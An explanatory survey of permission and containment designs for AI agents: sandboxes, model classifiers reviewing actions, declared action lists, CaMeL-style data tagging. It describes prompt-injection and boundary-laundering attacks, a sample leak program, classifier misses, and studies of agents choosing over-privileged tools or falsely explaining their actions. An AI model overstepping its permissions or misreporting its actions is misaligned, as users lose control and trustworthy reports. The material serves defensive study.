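The testers may have been less careful than usual because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its own product. Fatigue can't fully explain the result, since the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on. People in Yan's study blocked far more of the overreach, perhaps because a lounge pass is easier to judge than a shell command.

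Confirming only some actions, as Siri does, might preserve people's attention for the prompts that matter. But the system then has to decide which actions can run without a prompt.

### Sandboxing

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. The operating system enforces the limits on the command and on every program it starts, so they also apply to code inside a test. Anthropic presents this as an alternative to approving each shell command, because the developer can set the limits once and let the agent work within them.

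For Loose Leaf, the developer could let sandboxed commands write only in the project folder and connect only to the test database. The sandbox would block any other connection, whatever the command was for, so a test with the wrong database address couldn't delete Dana's photos.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, similarly uses a sandbox to limit where it can write and whether it can use the network, and a separate approval policy to determine when it must ask to go beyond those limits.

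Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's engineers write that someone has to configure each new capability, and that tasks needing the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. A test that downloads sample photos fails until the developer allows the site they come from. After several such exceptions, the sandbox may permit most of the connections an attacker would want. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its own designs after failures at trust boundaries and along network routes it had deliberately left open.

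Within its limits, a sandbox doesn't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones. The agent can correct the brewing timer or delete every file in the project folder, because both actions need the same write permission. Command rules can help tell the two apart, and the sandbox can limit the damage when the rules miss something.

### When a second model answers the prompts

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then approves most read-only actions and edits in the project folder. It sends most other actions to a classifier, a model that decides whether each one may run. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. Instructions planted in a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision.

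Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules because they would let commands skip the classifier. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` stay in effect, so the website's tests can still run without review.

In Anthropic's first published evaluation, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent tried to do more than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

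The classifier did much better than the 1,053 testers, blocking 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

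OpenAI has built a similar reviewer for Codex. Most actions run inside the sandbox, and a separate agent reviews requests to cross its boundary. A different reviewer answers the same requests, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls a "reviewer swap, not a permission grant". *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual approval mode. The reviewer approved around 99% of requests, slightly more than Claude Code's users do. The approval rate is therefore a poor measure of review quality, whether the reviewer is a person or a model.

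Anthropic acknowledges that any defense based on probabilities will miss some attacks or mistakes. Auto mode can also lose a restriction stated in conversation. If the developer tells the agent "don't push", the classifier should block attempts to send code to the server, but Claude Code may later drop that message when it shortens a long conversation. For a firm limit, Anthropic recommends a deny rule.

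### What 21 proposals and five products offer

Michael and Roesner sort 21 systems by how users specify a policy, how the system derives its working rules from that policy, and how it enforces those rules.

| Part of the system | Main options |
|---|---|
| Specifying the policy | Ordinary language, security labels, a fixed set of choices, structured rules or a program |
| Deriving the rules | A model predicts them, a model translates the user's policy, ordinary software translates it, or the system uses it exactly as written |
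| Enforcing the rules | A model, code that a model writes, ordinary code, the user, an outside service, or nothing beyond the agent's cooperation |

In these terms, Claude Code's allow and deny rules are structured rules that ordinary code applies as written.

They found that researchers mainly want to reduce the user's work, base policies on formal methods, or enforce them deterministically. Twelve systems try to reduce the user's work and eleven use formal methods, but none combines both with deterministic enforcement. None has a formal proof that its enforcement works correctly. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, though many commercial products do.

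The five commercial agents tested in May and June 2026 tended toward two extremes. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, with no way to approve any in advance. The testers found no permission settings in ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, and it opened Gmail without asking. Codex's automatic reviewer was off by default, and users could turn it on only for all tools at once. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, the testers couldn't find a way to permanently revoke access to a folder from within the app.

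Many users therefore have to choose between constant prompts and a model whose decisions they can't easily inspect or control. Michael and Roesner see fixed rules that require little effort from the user as the missing option between the two. They criticise Claude Code's auto mode for leaving every approval to a model, though Claude Code wasn't one of the five products. But according to Anthropic's documentation, the user's rules still settle some actions before they reach the classifier. Those rules are hard to write well when the tool they govern can run any program.

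### The case for broad tools

A general tool lets an agent do things that nobody thought to declare. If Loose Leaf's developer wants to rename 4,000 image files by date, the agent can write one short command. With narrow tools, it would need an action for renaming files in bulk, or have to make 4,000 separate calls. Missing actions also limited the command agent in Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' desktop experiments, and Google keeps screen automation as a fallback for cases where an action is missing.

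*Stop asking me (2026)*, a developer's guide to Claude Code's settings, describes a setup that allows every shell command except three, all of which would delete the whole disk or the user's home folder. The author argues that other mistakes are recoverable, visible in the project's version history or confined to a development environment.

That argument is reasonable for a project on a developer's laptop with good backups. It is much weaker when the laptop also holds passwords for a live database or can send email to customers, because version history can't bring back a sent message. A broad tool is easier to justify inside a tight sandbox than on a computer with access to everything the developer uses.

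### When agents choose more power than they need

Narrow tools also help when several tools can do the same job, because agents often choose one with more power than the task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks in eight areas, including coding, databases, business and healthcare.

Each task came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete it. In one task, an agent had to change an employee's manager in a company's records. The ordinary tools used the normal personnel process, with its checks and notifications. One of the more powerful tools wrote directly to the employee database, and another used master credentials to change every company directory.

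The researchers also made the ordinary tools fail temporarily, for instance with a message that the service was down for maintenance. The agent had five turns in which it could retry, switch to another ordinary tool or use a more powerful one. They counted a choice of tool tₕ as over-privileged if an untried, less powerful tool could still do the job:

there is a tool tₗ in U with p(tₗ) < p(tₕ)

Here U is the set of sufficient tools that the agent hasn't yet ruled out, and p is a tool's level of privilege.

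Six of the eleven models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of tasks. The highest rates were 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, both small models. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. The models most often took administrator-level access or skipped safety checks, and least often chose a tool that affected more people or systems than necessary.

Errors made this behavior more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An agent working on Loose Leaf's website might likewise switch to an administrator tool if a restricted database tool timed out twice.

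Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. One small model's rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% after such training, but another's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues got better results by training models specifically to prefer weaker tools, which reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler change. They added a privilege label, such as "administer, cost 9/10", to each tool's description and ran the same 544 tasks on eight models. The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while labels giving an irrelevant response time had no such effect. On most models, however, the privilege labels mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until the agent had tried all the ordinary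 ones.

The labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege. In the best result, the share of tasks that an agent completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. In nearly half the tasks, the agent still used a powerful tool or didn't finish. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend using labels in addition to enforcement, which can block a powerful tool even when the model calls it.

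Both studies simplify the developer's choice by guaranteeing that an ordinary tool is enough. In real work, the maintenance message might mean a delay of ten seconds or a whole day, and the personnel process might not support an unusual correction. Removing the administrator tool prevents the agent from using it unnecessarily, but also leaves the agent stuck when it has a good reason to use it. A policy written for a single task could withhold the tool only when it isn't needed, if someone can tell in advance whether the task will need it.

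## What a declared list guarantees and what it does not

An agent can't use an administrator tool it doesn't have, however badly its model behaves. A declared list can give the same kind of assurance about everything an agent does, but only if the software around the model meets three conditions.

### The guarantee

Let D be the set of declared actions, and let P(a, x) be the condition that the contract places on action a with parameters x. In Dana's calendar contract, D contains `list_events` and `move_event`, and P is true when a call meets the limits and the confirmation rule for its action. An effect is anything the agent reads, changes or sends.

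The guarantee rests on three premises:

1. Every effect has to pass the enforcement point.
2. The agent can't alter the enforcement point, including its copy of D and P.
3. Each action's implementation does only what its declaration describes.

If all three are true, every effect comes from a call (a, x) that satisfies

a ∈ D and P(a, x)

This holds because any effect, such as a moved meeting, must pass the enforcement point, so it must have come from a call that the enforcement point allowed. The agent can't alter the check, so that call named an action in D and met the action's condition. The action's implementation does only what the declaration describes, so the declaration covers the effect. The argument doesn't depend on what the model outputs, so the result holds even if an attacker dictates every call the model proposes.

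It does depend on who or what evaluates P. With MetaPermit's five questions or Claude Code's auto mode, P includes a model's judgment, which an attacker may be able to influence. If P includes a confirmation, that condition becomes true when Dana taps "Allow", whether or not she has read the prompt.

### How the premises fail

An agent with Full Disk Access can read Dana's messages even if she hasn't let it control the Messages app. The check on which apps the agent controls still works, but it doesn't run when the agent opens a file.

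Before macOS 27, such an agent could also have changed the Mac's privacy settings to give itself more access. macOS would then have enforced the new settings correctly, and everything the agent did would have been allowed by settings Dana never approved.

An implementation can also do more than it declares. The fake Google Maps server, for example, contacted an attacker's address during an ordinary call to a listed tool. `npm test` can cause accidental damage if the tests use the wrong database.

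AgentBox's firewall blocked the false server's connection without relying on the server's code. A lower-level check like this can replace the assumption that the server is honest with the assumption that the container and firewall work. The guarantee is less precise, because it limits which addresses the server can contact but not what the server does with a place name.

Zhou and Zhang give similar requirements for mechanically checking that an implementation stays within a policy. Software must be able to decide whether each rule is met, the description of a tool must include all its effects, and no action may bypass the confined environment.

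### What the guarantee leaves out

A contract permits a set of calls, but Dana wants only some of them on any given day. A deletion she didn't ask for, as in action poisoning, can therefore satisfy both D and P.

A declared list doesn't guarantee who chose an action's parameters, so it allows some data poisoning. A rule that permits transfers only to known recipients would stop a payment to a stranger. It wouldn't stop the agent from sending Lisa's salary details to another colleague who is also a known recipient, because the rule doesn't specify which of them Dana meant.

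P also checks only one call at a time. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates the purchase to two other agents, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user receives two items. A retry can have the same result if the first order went through but the confirmation never arrived.

A shared record can prevent two agents from both claiming the last item. Before each purchase, the system checks the remaining allowance and reserves part of it in one indivisible step. Each retry uses the original request's identifier, so the shop can recognise a duplicate. But after a timeout, an agent may choose a different shop or split the order, and the new request may not match the old identifier.

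Finally, the guarantee covers what the agent does, not what it tells the user. An agent can claim to have moved a meeting even though the enforcement point blocked the call. Muse, for example, gave Aten a false explanation of how it had read his messages.

### The confused deputy

An attacker who sends Dana an invitation has no authority over the rest of her calendar, but her agent does, and the attacker can try to make the agent use that authority for him. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, after an incident that Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

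Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine. The compiler kept a file of usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write files anywhere in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in SYSX too. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

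The compiler had both its own authority and that of the user who ran it, but it couldn't specify which to use for each file. Checking for forbidden names wouldn't have solved this, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some users could legitimately write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two kinds of authority, but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy preferred capabilities, in the older sense of unforgeable tickets. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. Because a capability both identifies a file and authorizes its use, a user without a capability for the billing file couldn't make the compiler overwrite it.

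Capabilities help less when a language model chooses among them. If Dana's agent held a separate capability for every meeting, a planted note could lead it to use the wrong one. The attacker only has to influence the choice, since the agent already has the authority. Giving the agent a capability for just the nine o'clock meeting would reduce the damage, but someone would have to work out in advance that the task needed only that meeting.

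Another approach is to track whether untrusted text influenced the choice. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines freedom from such attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted inputs can influence trusted operations.

### The lethal trifecta

A confused deputy attack requires only one misused action, but stealing data usually requires all three parts of the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

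*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, which met all three conditions by itself. It could read issues (public reports that anyone can file), access private code, and create pull requests (proposed code changes that other people may be able to read). An attacker could plant instructions in an issue, and an agent that followed them could copy private code into a public pull request.

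Companies have usually fixed such flaws by closing the route the data left by. They can't do this for a combination that a user assembles from several suppliers' tools. Willison advises those users to avoid the combination. He doesn't trust filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep looking for an attack that gets through.

The three conditions are what an attacker needs to steal data. An attacker who only wants to destroy Dana's photos needs untrusted text and a delete action, but does not need a way to send anything out. That helps explain why Apple's presenters extend the last condition to any action with a side effect.

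### 72 pairs from 40 permitted actions

Suppose Dana's assistant has 40 declared actions. Twelve of them read private data, such as messages or calendar events. Six others send data out, for instance by email or in a public post. The number of ways to read something and then send it is

12 × 6 = 72

Whoever wrote the contract may have had a good reason to include each of the 40 actions. But the enforcement point checks actions one at a time, so it allows all 72 pairs.

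| Change to the contract | Pairs that can run | Pairs that can run without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 72 |
| Remove one reading action | 66 | 66 |
| Remove one sending action | 60 | 60 |
| Remove all six sending actions | 0 | 0 |
| Confirm all six sending actions | 72 | 0 |

Removing a sending action eliminates twice as many read-and-send pairs as removing a reading action, but the agent can still steal data through any sending action that remains. Removing all six sending actions makes this kind of theft impossible, but also prevents the agent from answering an email.

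The problem grows quickly when a user adds tools from another supplier. If Dana installs a server with three more reading actions and two more sending actions, the total rises to 15 × 8 = 120 pairs. The five new actions add 48 pairs, including 42 that combine one supplier's action with the other's and that neither supplier is likely to have tested.

Confirming every sending action covers all the pairs and any longer chain that ends by sending something. The protection then depends on Dana noticing that the message contains the wrong data or has the wrong recipient. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, although a prompt that shows the recipient and the full message may be easier to judge than a shell command.

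A fixed rule could instead block all sending once the agent has read something private. The rule would also stop the assistant from emailing Lisa a document that Dana asked it to send. Unless the rule applied across conversations, it could miss text that an attacker had stored earlier, for example in the label of Siri's `createTimer` action.

The order of the calls is only a rough guide to the danger, which depends more on whether the outgoing message contains private data and whether untrusted text determined where it goes.

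### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, tracks both. It turns a request into a small program before the agent reads any outside content (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to send her project notes to whoever organised her nine o'clock meeting. The program might look like this:

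```python
meeting = find_event(day="today", start="09:00")
organiser = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the organiser's email address", meeting, EmailAddress
)
notes = read_document("Project notes")
send_email(recipient=organiser, body=notes)
```

CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A planning model reads Dana's request and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads the invitation or the notes.
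2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the invitation and returns an email address. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. It records that `organiser` came from the invitation, which someone else wrote.
5. Before `send_email` runs, a policy written in ordinary code checks those tags. It can block the email if the address isn't one Dana trusts or if its owner isn't allowed to read the notes. The system can also ask Dana.

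If the invitation contains an instruction to delete her other meetings, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but the model can't call tools and the program has no step that deletes meetings. A planted instruction can still make the model return the attacker's address, which the tags are meant to catch.

Willison proposed separating the two models in 2023. The DeepMind researchers showed that this separation alone left the recipient's address open to manipulation, and added the tags. They call the tags capabilities, although the tags describe data and do not authorize whoever holds them.

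CaMeL narrows the guarantee's D to the calls in one program and extends its P to cover where each parameter came from. Dana's assistant still has 72 possible pairs, but this program contains only two, because it reads the calendar and a document and then sends an email. The policy can check what flows from each source into that email.

Dana also gains privacy, because the company that runs the planning model receives her request but none of the documents. The quarantined model can be smaller, so it may be able to run on her own computer.

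### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Researchers often test such defenses on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks. In a passage Willison quotes, the DeepMind researchers claim that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but they also write that prompt injection is not fully solved.

Later tests support the security claim but show that CaMeL leaves many tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. Without an attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while SecureClaw, the paper's own system, completed 59. CaMeL's published code had to be adapted to the test setup, which may have affected its score.

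*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed. Without those checks, an attacker still can't add a call to the program, but may be able to change the recipient of a payment.

CaMeL seems to reduce stronger models' success rates less. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which a main agent delegated work to others. Protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers used no data policies in these tests, so full protection could lower success rates further.

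Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before reading any results. An ordinary agent can add a step after an unexpected result, but CaMeL can follow only the branches already in its program. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested date or machine and returned data for a similar one, which the main agent's program used without detecting the substitution.

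CaMeL is also a poor fit for a request such as "Do what Lisa asks in her email", because the actions are in text the planner isn't allowed to read. Willison (2025) describes a similar tradeoff in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quoting researchers who deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks to make the agents safer.

CaMeL also uses more computing. In a test with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task took 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output with CaMeL as with no defense. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simpler defenses, partly because a program is usually longer than a single tool call.

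Someone also has to write and update the policies. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge this burden and the risk that users will tire of approval prompts. Willison doubts that ordinary users should have to think about security policies at all, and hopes for well-chosen defaults.

### When protected agents work together

Protecting each agent separately doesn't always protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each running CaMeL. A user asked the main agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' records from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

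The main agent's planner never read the planted text. But its program inserted the summary into a written request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted. The notification agent sent the Slack message and then emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treated as untrusted became a trusted instruction for another.

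Multi-CaMeL passes instructions and data between agents separately. The receiving planner reads a fixed instruction, such as "send the provided content", while the interpreter keeps the content and its tags hidden from the planner.

The researchers then ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tasks without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separately protected agents used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks might still succeed.

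### Leaks the tags can miss

Information can also escape without any private text appearing in a message. Garby and colleagues show how, using an account balance. The same problem could affect Dana's calendar:

```python
visit = True
flag = True
if hospital_appointment_today:   # private
    flag = False
if flag:
    visit = False
if visit:
    send_email(recipient="stranger@example.com", body="Hello")
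```

If Dana has an appointment, `flag` becomes false and receives a private tag. The program then skips the line that would change `visit`, which stays true without a private tag, so the email goes out. If she has no appointment, no email goes out. The stranger can learn whether she has an appointment from whether the email arrives.

An attacker can't easily get CaMeL to run this program, because its planner doesn't read the attacker's text. The example mainly undermines the claim that the tags follow every flow of information. Garby and colleagues found another leak in the code that retries a failed program. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about private data, and repeated attempts can reveal more.

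The programming language LLMbda labels every value, and its designers used proof-checking software to verify its protection against such flows. The proof doesn't cover what someone might learn from a program that never finishes, and programmers can make explicit exceptions for values they decide to trust. In the banking tests, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off.

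### Clicks and whole plans

Policies for tagged data are much harder to write when an agent clicks on a screen, because it is hard to tell from a click what it will do. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, but without data policies. The adapted version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

The planner had to prepare for many possible screens. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo. Attackers still couldn't add steps, but they could influence which branch ran. For example, if the program included a step to close a cookie notice, the agent could click an advertisement that looked like one and open a malicious site.

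*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before it starts. Its software maps the program's possible paths and tests each rule against them. A rule could require Loose Leaf's agent to back up photos before deleting any, whereas Apple's app skills can suggest this order but not enforce it. If a path breaks a rule, the software describes that path, and the planner can try again before any tool has run.

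CaMeLoT can also require something to happen before the agent finishes, such as closing or escalating a security incident. A list of permitted actions can't require this, since an agent that does nothing never breaks it. To keep the check manageable, the software treats loops as if they could repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs.

### The schemes compared

The last column shows what happens when an agent tries something its list, grant or plan doesn't include.

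| Scheme | Who declares or sets the limits | Who enforces them | How fine they are | What happens to unlisted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App Intents with Siri AI | The app's developer, using Apple's schemas where they fit | Apple's system and the app's code | One action with typed parameters | Siri can't call them |
| Android permissions | The app's developer requests access; Android or the user grants it | Android | A kind of access, such as changing the calendar | Android refuses access the manifest doesn't name |
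| AppFunctions | The app's developer | Android and the app's code | One function, though the user's grant covers the whole app | Agents can't call them, but Gemini can operate some apps through the screen |
| Broad access on the Mac | The user grants access; nobody declares actions | macOS | The whole Mac, or chosen apps and folders | macOS allows any action within the granted access |
| MCP tools | The server's developer | The server, with optional checks by the client | One tool with typed inputs | The server should reject them, but its own code may do more than its tools describe |
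| AgentBound | The server's developer; the user approves details | AgentBox | Folders, network addresses and other resources | AgentBox blocks access outside the manifest |
| Website permission file | The site's owner | The agent's software, voluntarily | One page element or type of interaction | The agent can use elements that no rule covers, unless the site blocks it |
| AC4A | The app's developers map its resources; the user grants permissions | AC4A | One kind of action on one resource, such as a day | AC4A blocks calls without permission, but unlisted parts of a web page stay visible |
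| MiniScope | The service defines scopes; an algorithm selects them | MiniScope | A group of operations | MiniScope asks the user for another scope |
| MetaPermit | Its designers write the rules; a model answers questions about each call | Ordinary software | One call with its parameters | There is no list, so the rules judge every call |
| Claude Code's command rules | The user | Claude Code | The text of a command | Claude Code may allow, ask, review or block, depending on the mode |
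| Claude Code's sandbox | The user | The operating system | Folders and network addresses | The sandbox blocks access outside its limits |
| CaMeL | A model plans each task; people write the policies | CaMeL's interpreter | One call, including where its data came from | They can't run, because the program doesn't contain them |
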